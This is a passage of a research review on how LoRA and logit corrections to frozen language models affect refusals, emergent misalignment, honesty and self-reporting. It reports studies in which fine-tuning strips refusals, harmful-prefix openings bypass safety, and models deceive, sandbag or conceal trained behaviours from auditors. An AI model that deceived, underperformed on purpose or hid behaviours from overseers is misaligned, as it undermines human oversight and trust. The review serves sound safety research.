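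The classifier often mistook single-letter replies for harmful ones, which had a large effect on the scores. After training on school science questions, the share of replies marked as harmful rose from 27% to 49% for the smaller Qwen model and from 7% to 36% for the larger one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model and helps reveal incoherent replies.

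Measured safety also depends on the choice of harmful requests. After training on GSM8K, the larger Llama looked safer than the original model on one set of requests and less safe on another. Results vary by chance too. In the most extreme case, Fraser and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the random seed and on chance in generating the replies. Variation of that size cannot explain the gap of 21 percentage points between LoRA and full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, but a single run of each method could not establish a gap of five points.

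## Can a small correction make a model misbehave broadly?

A language model can keep refusing dangerous requests and still give dangerous answers to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by training GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code and no warning. The trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) stress that the resulting behaviour is worse than anything in the training data. Even a rank-1 LoRA, trained with every original weight frozen, can cause emergent misalignment. It is much less clear whether small corrections are more likely to cause it than full fine-tuning.

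### One direction is enough

Most researchers measure the effect with the same eight open-ended questions, including one about how to make a quick buck. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cutoff keeps models that merely ramble from being mistaken for malicious ones.

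GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these eight questions about 20% of the time, but Betley and colleagues had picked the questions because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Turner and colleagues found later in 2025 that a single rank-1 LoRA was enough to make a model misbehave broadly, even though it can only add one vector, at varying strength, to a layer's output.

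Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on a frozen Qwen2.5-14B, using risky financial advice as training data. Misaligned answers again rose sharply, but the models showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests. A developer who tested only refusals could have missed the problem. The adapter had few parameters, but the set-up multiplied its output by 256, so the correction was not necessarily weak.

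### The Oxford experiment

These results show that a small correction can cause broad misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, asked whether full fine-tuning on the same data would cause it too. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with both methods on 6,000 of the insecure code examples, using the same starting weights and prompt format.

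The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after training with a rank-32 LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The difference appeared in all four pairs of training runs and in a version of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions. When the training data was secure code, the LoRA's rate was only about 0.1%, so LoRA training alone did not cause the misaligned answers.

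Within LoRA, the smallest correction did the most damage. The table gives the results for one run at each rank.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of prose answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which the judge rarely marks as misaligned. This could make a well-trained model look safe. But the misalignment rate also fell among prose answers, so the switch to code cannot explain the whole trend. Drake and Eberstadt also prompted a fully fine-tuned coding model to reason in words first. About 90% of its answers were then prose, and at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

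As in many of the refusal comparisons, the methods learned different amounts of the narrow task, but here full fine-tuning wrote more insecure code than the low-rank LoRAs and still misbehaved less. After 11 training steps, its insecure-code rate was 3.1%, close to the rank-8 LoRA's 3.2%, but only 6 of its 800 answers were misaligned. If the two insecure-code figures are comparable, full fine-tuning misbehaved less than the rank-8 LoRA even when both had learned the task equally well.

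The learning rates also differed, at 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt tried full fine-tuning at three rates, including LoRA's, for one to three passes through the data. In every run, at most 1.6% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain why full fine-tuning didn't show the effect. These runs did not vary LoRA's learning rate, so a different rate might reduce LoRA's misbehaviour.

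Full fine-tuning did not prevent misalignment when the training data was openly harmful. The 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, compared with about 1% after training on good medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt did not train a LoRA on the medical data.

### A harmful character already in the model

Drake and Eberstadt explain the difference by what each kind of update can represent. Their model already contains a pattern of activity associated with a generally harmful character, which researchers call a persona. A low-rank correction has too few independent directions to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. Strengthening the persona takes fewer directions and has a similar effect, because a malicious character would also write insecure code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill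 without strengthening the persona. Bad medical advice is closer to general harmfulness, so learning it leads to broad misbehaviour whatever the update's capacity.

To look for the persona, they averaged the model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. Call the resulting direction P, and let D be the change in the model's average activations after training. The cosine

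cos(D, P) = D · P / (‖D‖ ‖P‖)

is 1 if training moved the model exactly along P, 0 if it moved at right angles, and −1 if it moved the opposite way. The value was +0.17 for the rank-1 LoRA, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Random directions gave values near zero.

These numbers fit the explanation but are weaker evidence for it than they appear. A cosine of 0.17 means that only about 3% of the squared length of the change lay along P. The researchers also derived P from LoRA-trained models, which favours LoRA, although LoRAs trained on secure code still scored about zero. Full fine-tuning moved away from P almost as much on secure code (−0.065 on average) as on insecure code (−0.073), so its negative value reflects the method more than anything it learned about insecure code.

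Interventions give better evidence that the direction affects behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt took P from one model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its original pretraining. Adding a fixed vector to a frozen model is the simplest kind of correction. Adding P produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random vectors of the same length. The average covers three training runs; a fourth gave too few misaligned answers to compute a direction.

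Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice also cut its misbehaviour rate from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. The direction therefore contributes to the misbehaviour, but about half of the misbehaviour remained without it.

A further test measured whether the persona makes the training answers easier to predict. Moving the original model's activations towards P lowered its training loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. The slope was also −0.37 on secure code, so most of the benefit was not specific to insecure code. After full fine-tuning, the slope had shrunk to −0.004, as one would expect if the model no longer needed the persona.

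Limiting the size of a weight update did not have the harmful effect that limiting its rank did. When Drake and Eberstadt penalised full fine-tuning for moving far from the original weights, misaligned answers stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%, even with a penalty so strong that the model stopped learning to write insecure code. In this model, the number of directions available to the update seems to matter more than its size, so limits on rank and size are different safeguards.

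The researchers then compared four datasets under full fine-tuning. How openly harmful the training text looked did not predict the outcome. Extreme sports advice was rated the most explicit but gave a rate of 6.4%, compared with 13.9% for financial advice and 21.7% for medical advice. The slope of the loss along P ranked all four datasets, including code, correctly. A random ordering would be correct one time in 24, so the match is only suggestive.

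### Other models, other ranks

Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on smaller models from the same family, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the low-rank peak did not appear. The rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. They suggest that the persona is not yet available as a shortcut for insecure code in models of this size. This is plausible, but the main finding still rests on one model size in one family.

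Evidence from outside the family is mixed. Drake and Eberstadt trained Gemma-2-27B on the same insecure code, and its misaligned answers rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. They also cite a 2025 study in which full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o. They suggest that insecure code may lie closer to general harmfulness in GPT-4o, but they have no way to measure that distance, and until someone can measure it in advance, the explanation fits either outcome.

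A larger comparison of ranks found the reverse trend. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice and sycophantic answers. Averaged across models and datasets, the share of misaligned answers rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. Each combination had only one run, but all four models misbehaved more at rank 128 than at rank 4.

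Nghiem and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning on two sets of openly harmful advice. All 24 runs produced misalignment rates between 17% and 37%. On one of the datasets, Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 12–18% with a rank-16 LoRA and 28–34% with full fine-tuning. They conclude that the low rank had been suppressing misalignment in this model.

The two sets of results may be compatible, since the Oxford explanation predicts that openly harmful data will cause misbehavior at any capacity, but it does not predict that more capacity will make the misbehavior worse. A simpler explanation for that increase could be that the larger corrections learned the harmful data more thoroughly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that, in most cases, misalignment rose as training loss fell, and that different learning schedules made little difference to this pattern. Comparing corrections of different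 ranks at equal training loss would test this simpler explanation.

Soligo and colleagues had also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). Drake and Eberstadt say this comparison does not test the case in which they found a difference, because it used a 14-billion-parameter model and openly harmful text. Soligo and colleagues argue that a model can reduce its training loss more easily by becoming broadly harmful than by learning to be harmful on only one subject. The Oxford study accepts much of this but adds that the easiest solution depends on how much the correction can represent.

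Training on insecure code does not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 LoRAs on it for 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three more did in one of the two. Misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task. Stopping earlier could avoid it while keeping an average of 93% of the task gain.

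Training on bad medical advice misaligned all 12 models. Misalignment began after the models had learned about 39% of the task on average, and stopping early never prevented it while keeping 90% of the task gain. Frozen weights and a rank limit protected none of these models. The test also included questions about harm and human safety, which are close to the medical data, so some of the change may be ordinary learning rather than a spread to new subjects.

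### One persona or several

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative to the persona explanation. They argue that the effects of harmful training spread to whatever resembles the training data, as in most learning. They measured how far each test question lay from the average training question in the original model's activations. The nearer a question was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they prompted models to play an evil character, harm was not consistently related to distance.

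Their account gives another reason why code data might do less damage than medical advice, since ordinary questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. When the same content was rewritten from advice into code, or the reverse, the advice version caused more misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found something similar with LoRAs on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Misalignment spread more readily to prompts asking for the same kind of work, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same subject.

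Li, Dai and colleagues also found that the harmful direction from code training does not carry over to advice training. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own harmful direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction from a code-trained version raised them to 15.3%. A defence that blocks a known harmful direction could therefore increase misalignment if the new data activate a different one.

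The Oxford results partly agree. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from their four datasets after correcting for the uneven spread of the model's activations. They found a cosine of 0.27 between the code and medical directions, and cosines between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs. They conclude that the persona is a set of partly overlapping directions. There may therefore be some shared structure, but not a single evil character that any small correction might release.

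Measurement problems add further doubt. Rao and colleagues at first found that a few dozen examples of good financial advice realigned their misaligned models, and that the models then resisted further harmful training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, harmful training misaligned the models again. In addition, the abrupt changes inside the adapter reported in earlier work did not reliably accompany changes in behaviour.

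In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in very different ways, such as deception in one and abuse in another. Rates of 3.4% and 0.3% are therefore weak evidence about which dispositions changed. The absolute difference is also small, about 27 answers in 800 against 3, and the Oxford rank-32 LoRA's own rate varied from 3.4% to 5.1% between experiments.

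### Changing the training instead of the rank

If a low-rank correction uses the persona as a shortcut, removing the reason for the shortcut should reduce broad misbehaviour. Inoculation does this by adding a prompt to the training examples to make the bad behaviour legitimate. Drake and Eberstadt described the insecure code as part of a requested security exercise, then tested the model without that description. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0% in the instruction-tuned model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the other version. The correction was still a rank-32 LoRA, so the change in the training prompt caused the drop.

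Inoculation also reduced how well the model learned the narrow task, with the insecure share of its coherent code falling from 28% to 10%. This is welcome if the insecure code was in the data by accident, but it means the two models did not gain equally on the task.

A model that does well on the standard questions may still misbehave in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, a setup much like the Oxford inoculation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the same questions were presented as material for a class. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when its activations are closer to those of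 the inoculation prompt.

Training a model on its own answers can reduce this hidden misbehaviour, as it reduced damage to refusals. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they used that prompt again after training, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on its own answers did not help every model they tried.

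Drake and Eberstadt also blocked the persona direction throughout LoRA training on insecure code, then removed the block for testing. Misaligned answers fell to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they blocked a random direction. The model still learned to write insecure code at nearly the same rate.

A similar intervention backfired when a 7-billion-parameter model was fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Pushing the model's activations away from the harmful direction during training raised its rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%, with an increase in all three training runs. Pushing them in random directions gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%.

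They explain that training compensates for the intervention. Suppose fitting the medical answers requires moving 2 units along the harmful direction, and the intervention subtracts 4. Training can still fit the answers by learning to move 6 units, and all 6 remain when the intervention stops. An earlier method from research on persona vectors uses the same logic in reverse. It adds the harmful direction during training, so the weights need to move less in that direction.

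Constraining internal features linked to misalignment can also stop working as training continues. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), this worked well for one pass through the training data, but the misaligned behaviour later returned even though the constraints were still in place.

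## Does a frozen base keep its honesty?

A frozen base keeps the knowledge that honest answers draw on, but the corrected model may stop expressing it. Honesty involves giving true answers, expressing calibrated confidence, admitting ignorance and not deceiving, and the correction affects each of these differently. Researchers have measured true answers and admitting ignorance fairly often, deception occasionally, and calibration hardly at all.

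### True answers

The best-known result in favour of output corrections is from 2024, when Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows their results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Version | True | Informative | Both | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned base | 60.0% | 93.6% | 53.9% | 42.3% |
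| Proxy-tuned | 92.3% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| Directly tuned (chat version) | 85.8% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 68.3% |

On open-ended questions, the corrected model gave true answers more often than the chat version, and its answers were almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that correcting the output may preserve knowledge better than changing the weights. Two of their other results make this doubtful. The chat version scored 9 points higher on multiple choice, which also draws on knowledge. The small chat model that supplied the correction, on its own, gave answers that were both true and informative 81.3% of the time, more often than the large chat version, so the corrected model's advantage may have come from the small model's way of answering.

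Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested corrections to models already tuned to follow instructions. One was a learned logit adapter with 2.3 million parameters, trained on 512 questions from a dataset other than TruthfulQA. On all 817 TruthfulQA questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave true and informative answers 61.1% of the time without the adapter and 59.1% with it. The difference could be due to chance, and the test could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 5 points. The adapter lowered Llama's score on a second benchmark by 5.8 points, but it raised a Qwen model's TruthfulQA score by 3.9 points.

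Sun also trained a LoRA, which scored 49% in a preliminary test of 100 questions, compared with 60% for the logit adapter and 59% for the uncorrected model. This fits Kishore's finding that a correction at the logits does less damage than one inside the network, but the sample is small and the scores depend heavily on the judge model. The logit adapter scored 1 point above the uncorrected model with one judge and 21 points below it with another.

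These corrections were meant to improve truthfulness, but a correction trained for another purpose can reduce it by teaching the model new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by fully fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data and tested the model on other questions.

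The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on the test questions fell as it learned them. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the examples are known and the model has learned only those, the formula gives 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown half too, accuracy drops to 36.4%. Stopping early avoided most of the harm. In the extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the questions it had originally known best when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

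Gekhman and colleagues left open whether LoRA would behave differently. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained rank-1 LoRAs on up to 3,000 facts that were new to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TruthfulQA scores fell as the number of new facts grew. In almost every setup, the model's recall of existing facts worsened more often than it improved, even though the original weights were unchanged. Mixing in facts that the model had already learned reduced the damage, but the model then learned fewer new ones. With ten familiar facts for every new one, it learned only 48% of the 3,000 new facts, compared with 98% without them.

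*RL's Razor* found that staying close to the original outputs reduces forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a follow-up to the work on new facts, supports this finding. It reports that freezing some groups of parameters reduced hallucination and preserved task performance, but the model failed to retain the new facts. Penalising drift in the model's outputs let it learn the task and the new facts while keeping the old ones.

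### Calibrated confidence

A correction can spoil calibration without changing any answers. Suppose a calibrated base chooses between two answers, gives the first a probability of 70%, and is right 70% of the time in such cases. A correction then adds 2 to the first answer's logit regardless of whether that answer is correct. The probability rises to 95% but accuracy stays at 70%, so the average Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.27. If the correction subtracts 2 instead, the system switches to the second answer with 76% confidence and is right only 30% of the time.

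The frozen base can still supply the original probabilities. A logit correction uses them anyway, while a LoRA requires a second pass with the adapter switched off to get them. In the second case above, the base would give the new answer a probability of 30%, which is right. But this works only if the correction adds no knowledge, because the base's low confidence in a fact it never learned would be misleading.

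We have little direct evidence of how large these effects are. The experiments on logit corrections described so far mostly measure whether answers are right, not whether confidence matches accuracy. Pletenev and colleagues report that their LoRA-tuned model became more confident and rarely declined to answer. This suggests overconfidence, but it is not a measurement of calibration error.

### Admitting ignorance

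Training data can teach a model to admit ignorance or to stop admitting it. In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on data in which half the facts were unknown to it, and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". With early stopping, this model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while a model trained on the real answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Of all the test questions, the model that could decline got 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% for the other model. Longer training barely changed the results of the model that could decline.

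A model that stops admitting ignorance may still have the information it needs to do so. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The model became much worse at declining questions it could not answer. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the original model. The same probe still worked well after either kind of fine-tuning. Further training on examples of admitting ignorance restored much of the lost behaviour within 60 updates.

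The signal survives full fine-tuning, so freezing is not necessary to preserve it. A logit correction does guarantee that the signal survives, because the base computes exactly the same activations for the same text. But a probe can detect information that the model does not use, and the probe might partly rely on differences in wording between the two kinds of question. The quick recovery is also ambiguous, because 60 updates could either revive an old habit of declining or teach a new one.

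Shi and colleagues then reset about 20% of the parameters to their values before fine-tuning, choosing neurons that mattered for honesty but little for the task. They adjusted the reset parameters to fit the rest. The average score for recognising unanswerable questions rose from 52 to 73 out of 100 across five tests, while accuracy on the new task barely changed, from 30.7% to 30.3%. Removing part of a correction can restore honesty without giving up the task gain. Resetting randomly chosen neurons, with the same kind of adjustment, raised the score to 65, so much of the improvement did not depend on which neurons were chosen.

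Some LoRAs seem to make a model more likely to express uncertainty, though the evidence is only a handful of examples. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes LoRAs trained to detect invented names and facts. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B with such a LoRA attached still named the wrong referee for a match but added that it could not confirm the answer.

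### Not deceiving

Narrow harmful training can cause emergent misalignment and can also make a model contradict its own beliefs. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained rank-32 LoRAs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with either correct or flawed answers in coding, mathematics and medicine. On the part of the MASK pressure test that asks for facts, the honesty score was 56.9% after training on correct mathematics answers and 34.3% after training on flawed ones. For medicine, the scores were 55.1% and 38.0%.

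On DeceptionBench, which compares a model's reasoning with its final answer, the deception rate was 26.9% before training, 22.2% after training on correct medical data and 34.5% after training on seriously wrong medical data. The test has only 180 questions, so the two trained models differ by about 20 answers.

A more realistic test mixed bad medical advice into 10,000 ordinary instructions. Llama's honesty score on the factual questions was 62.8% with no bad advice, 50.4% with 1% and 39.4% with 10%. General knowledge, mathematics and coding scores hardly changed at the mixtures tested, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the drop in honesty.

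The control runs deserve more attention than Hu, Wang and colleagues give them. A LoRA trained only on the ordinary instructions raised honesty on factual questions from 47.8% to 62.8%, but cut it from 70.8% to 29.2% on questions about statistics. Harmless data had a similar effect on a Qwen model's statistics score. Some other changes are hard to believe. For example, the same Qwen model's honesty about disinformation rose from 44% to 98% after training on seriously wrong medical advice. A single average would hide these swings, and some of them may reflect changes in how the models respond to the test's format. Freezing the base weights did not prevent dishonesty in these experiments, but there was no comparison with full fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether freezing reduces it.

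A correction also makes a lie harder to define. Suppose a base gives a 90% probability that a product is unsafe, and a correction trained on sales conversations makes the system call it safe, whether or not anyone applies pressure. MASK would count the system as honest but mistaken, even though the frozen base still rates the product unsafe. Comparing the system's statements with the base's own answers would reveal the conflict, but it would also flag every case where the correction had fixed a mistake.

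### Explaining an answer the base did not choose

A corrected system may also give a false account of why it answered as it did. Suppose the base would have answered no, the correction changes this to yes, and the user asks why. The conversation now shows yes as the base's own answer. If the correction has little effect on explanations, the base will generate reasons for an answer it would not have given, without mentioning the correction that caused it.

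No experiment seems to have tested this directly with a learned correction, but several come close. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", in the output of 19 open models as they wrote it. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% stated that a word had been substituted. Replies that offered an explanation usually gave a false one, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user. A learned correction would produce fluent text, so it would presumably be even harder to notice.

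The models' next-token predictions did become less certain after each swap, so the swap affected the models even when their replies did not mention it. Cetoli concludes that being perturbed and remarking on it are different capacities. In a system with a logit correction, engineers could compare the base's probabilities with the corrected ones at each token and record where the correction changed the choice, without needing the model to notice.

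Models' explanations also tend to justify whatever answer they have already given. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), models chose from ten options, and chance determined the choice in each run. Their later preference matched that choice in about 99% of runs, and their explanations justified it. A model would probably also prefer and justify an option that a correction had selected.

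The base's confidence may also depend on the answer it can see. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a language model is biased towards its earlier answer when that answer is visible. The bias almost disappeared when the researchers told the model that another model had given the answer. A base might therefore be too confident in a corrected answer that looks like its own. Labelling the answer as another component's might help, though nobody appears to have tried this with a correction.

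Self-reports can also lag behind behaviour during training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a rank-8 LoRA on Qwen3-32B to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences such as how much noise matters in a washing machine. They then asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute, which they had never trained it to report. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. A developer who stopped at step 1,000 because the task score looked good would have had a model that misdescribed the preferences it acted on.

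Where the LoRA stored the preferences seems to matter. In models whose reports were inaccurate, choices depended most on the adapter at layer 49 of 64, while reports depended most on the one at layer 38. In models with accurate reports, both depended most on layer 38. Atkinson and colleagues also trained a 40-layer model with adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and its reports were much more accurate than when they adapted every layer.

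If this holds more widely, anyone choosing where to put a correction faces a trade-off. A correction at the logits did the least damage in Kishore's experiment, but it acts after the last layer, where the base's mechanisms for describing its own behaviour have no access to it. The evidence on reporting comes from one artificial task about fictional characters, which models below 32 billion parameters mostly failed when every layer had an adapter.

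### Adapters that report on the model

The reverse design keeps the model fixed and trains a correction to make it report honestly on itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) began with hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each fine-tuned for a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They froze these versions and trained a single LoRA across all of them to make each one describe its own behaviour when asked. A second stage of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones.

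They then tried the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An automated investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter correctly described the behaviour at least occasionally for 50 of the 56 models. An auditor can attach it for questioning and remove it afterwards, so the model people use stays the same.

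The reports are far from complete or reliable. One model had 52 behaviours that exploited biases in a reward model. It reported 16 with the adapter and 2 without, but never mentioned the goal that connected them. When Shenoy and colleagues examined two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33% of the adapter's reports described something like deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of its reports on similar models that did not underperform. The adapter also reported behaviours only 8% to 10% of the time when they had been present in the base throughout the adapter's training, compared with 22% to 26% when the same behaviours were added later.

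Training an adapter to report a model's internal signals can also change those signals. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that a model tuned this way describes the signals of the tuned model, even when the training labels came from the original. The paper tests an alternative that switches the LoRA adapter off while the model reads the text under inspection and on while it writes the report, so the signals come from the frozen original.

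The paper also sets a stricter standard for an honest report, which must match the model's natural signals and change correctly when experimenters alter them. A model that meets only the first requirement may be guessing from the text. Experimenters could test a corrected chatbot the same way, by switching the correction on and off and checking whether the adapter's report of what caused the answer changes with it.

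## Do the failures and remedies of robotics carry over to language models?

Language models share several failures with robots, but similar failures can have different causes, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Limiting the size of a correction, for example, helps only if the failure occurs because the correction is too large.

| Failure | Robot example | Language model example | Same mechanism? |
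|---|---|---|---|
| The correction overpowers the base | A residual without a bound grows larger than the base's own action | A LoRA trained on ten harmful examples removes most refusals | Partly |
| The correction is too small to repair a wrong base | A correction worth 2 cm cannot move the gripper to a bowl 20 cm away | A correction to the style of answers cannot supply missing mathematical skill | No |
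| The correction carries the base into unfamiliar situations | A nudge gives the camera a view that no demonstration contained | A changed opening leaves the base continuing an answer it would have refused to begin | At first, but the base then behaves differently |
| The prior is confidently wrong | A cloned policy is most certain where it has no data | A chat model is nearly certain of a stock opening that the new task does not use | Partly |
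| The policy games the reward | A lander avoids interventions by never landing | A teacher avoids negative replies by staying silent | Yes |

### Overpowering the base and failing to repair it

Yuan and colleagues could limit their robot's residual because it had the same units as the base's action. In a language model, a correction changes which of two options is more likely once it exceeds the gap between them, and that gap varies from prompt to prompt. A refusal with a probability of 99% leads by 4.6 in log-odds, while one with a probability of 55% leads by 0.2, so a correction too small to overturn the first can overturn the second.

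Training can close even large gaps quickly. In *RefusalGuard*, a LoRA trained on ten harmful examples made Llama-3.1-8B comply with 70.5% of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

A correction that is too small fails for different reasons in robotics and in language models. The gripper has to cross the distance between two bowls, but a language model can switch from one token to any other in a single step. The language model usually falls short because it lacks knowledge or skill. The large model that Liu and colleagues corrected with two small ones remained much worse at arithmetic than the official chat version, and scaling up the same correction would not have taught it more.

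### A changed opening

A correction changes the base policy's next input, whether that input is a robot's state or the text a language model is continuing. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this makes refusals fragile, because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then took the same model before its safety training and forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, so a few opening words prevented most of the harmful replies without any safety training. The KL divergence between the two models on harmful answers was also high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

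In the reverse test, the chat model's reply began with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The model normally gave almost no harmful replies, but it gave them 42.1% of the time after five such tokens and 57.0% of the time after 40.

A residual could have the same effect by accident. Suppose a correction trained for legal drafting raises the chance of a compliant opening to a dangerous request from 1% to 30%, but does not adjust the base's predictions for later tokens. If the frozen base continues half of those openings into harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.5% to 15%, even though the base alone generates almost all of their text.

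The robot's base can then produce little more than a guess, while the language model's base can fluently continue a harmful answer because it learned to do so before its safety training.

The language model may also still represent the harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's hidden states separate harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer, but this signal is strong only when the experimenters insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the later step that turns it into a refusal. A robot in an unfamiliar state may have no comparable signal to recover.

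One remedy resembles teaching a robot to recover from its mistakes. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which a harmful answer, often up to 100 tokens long, breaks off into a refusal. After training on these and ordinary instructions, the chat model gave harmful replies at most 4.5% of the time when its reply started with harmful text. Its win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

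The retrained model also withstood later fine-tuning better. After training on dialogue summaries, it gave harmful replies 2.1% of the time, while the original chat model did so 23.4% of the time. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 55.2% and 88.9%. This remedy changes the base model, so a developer would have to apply it before freezing the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that other training can deepen refusals too. Averaged over three models, its method raised a measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe tokens from 3.3 to 9.0 between positions 20 and 100 of a reply.

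### A limit for each token

Qi and colleagues also limited how far fine-tuning could move each token's probability. Ordinary training raises the probability of every token in the training answer. Their method multiplies the strength of each push by

2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β),

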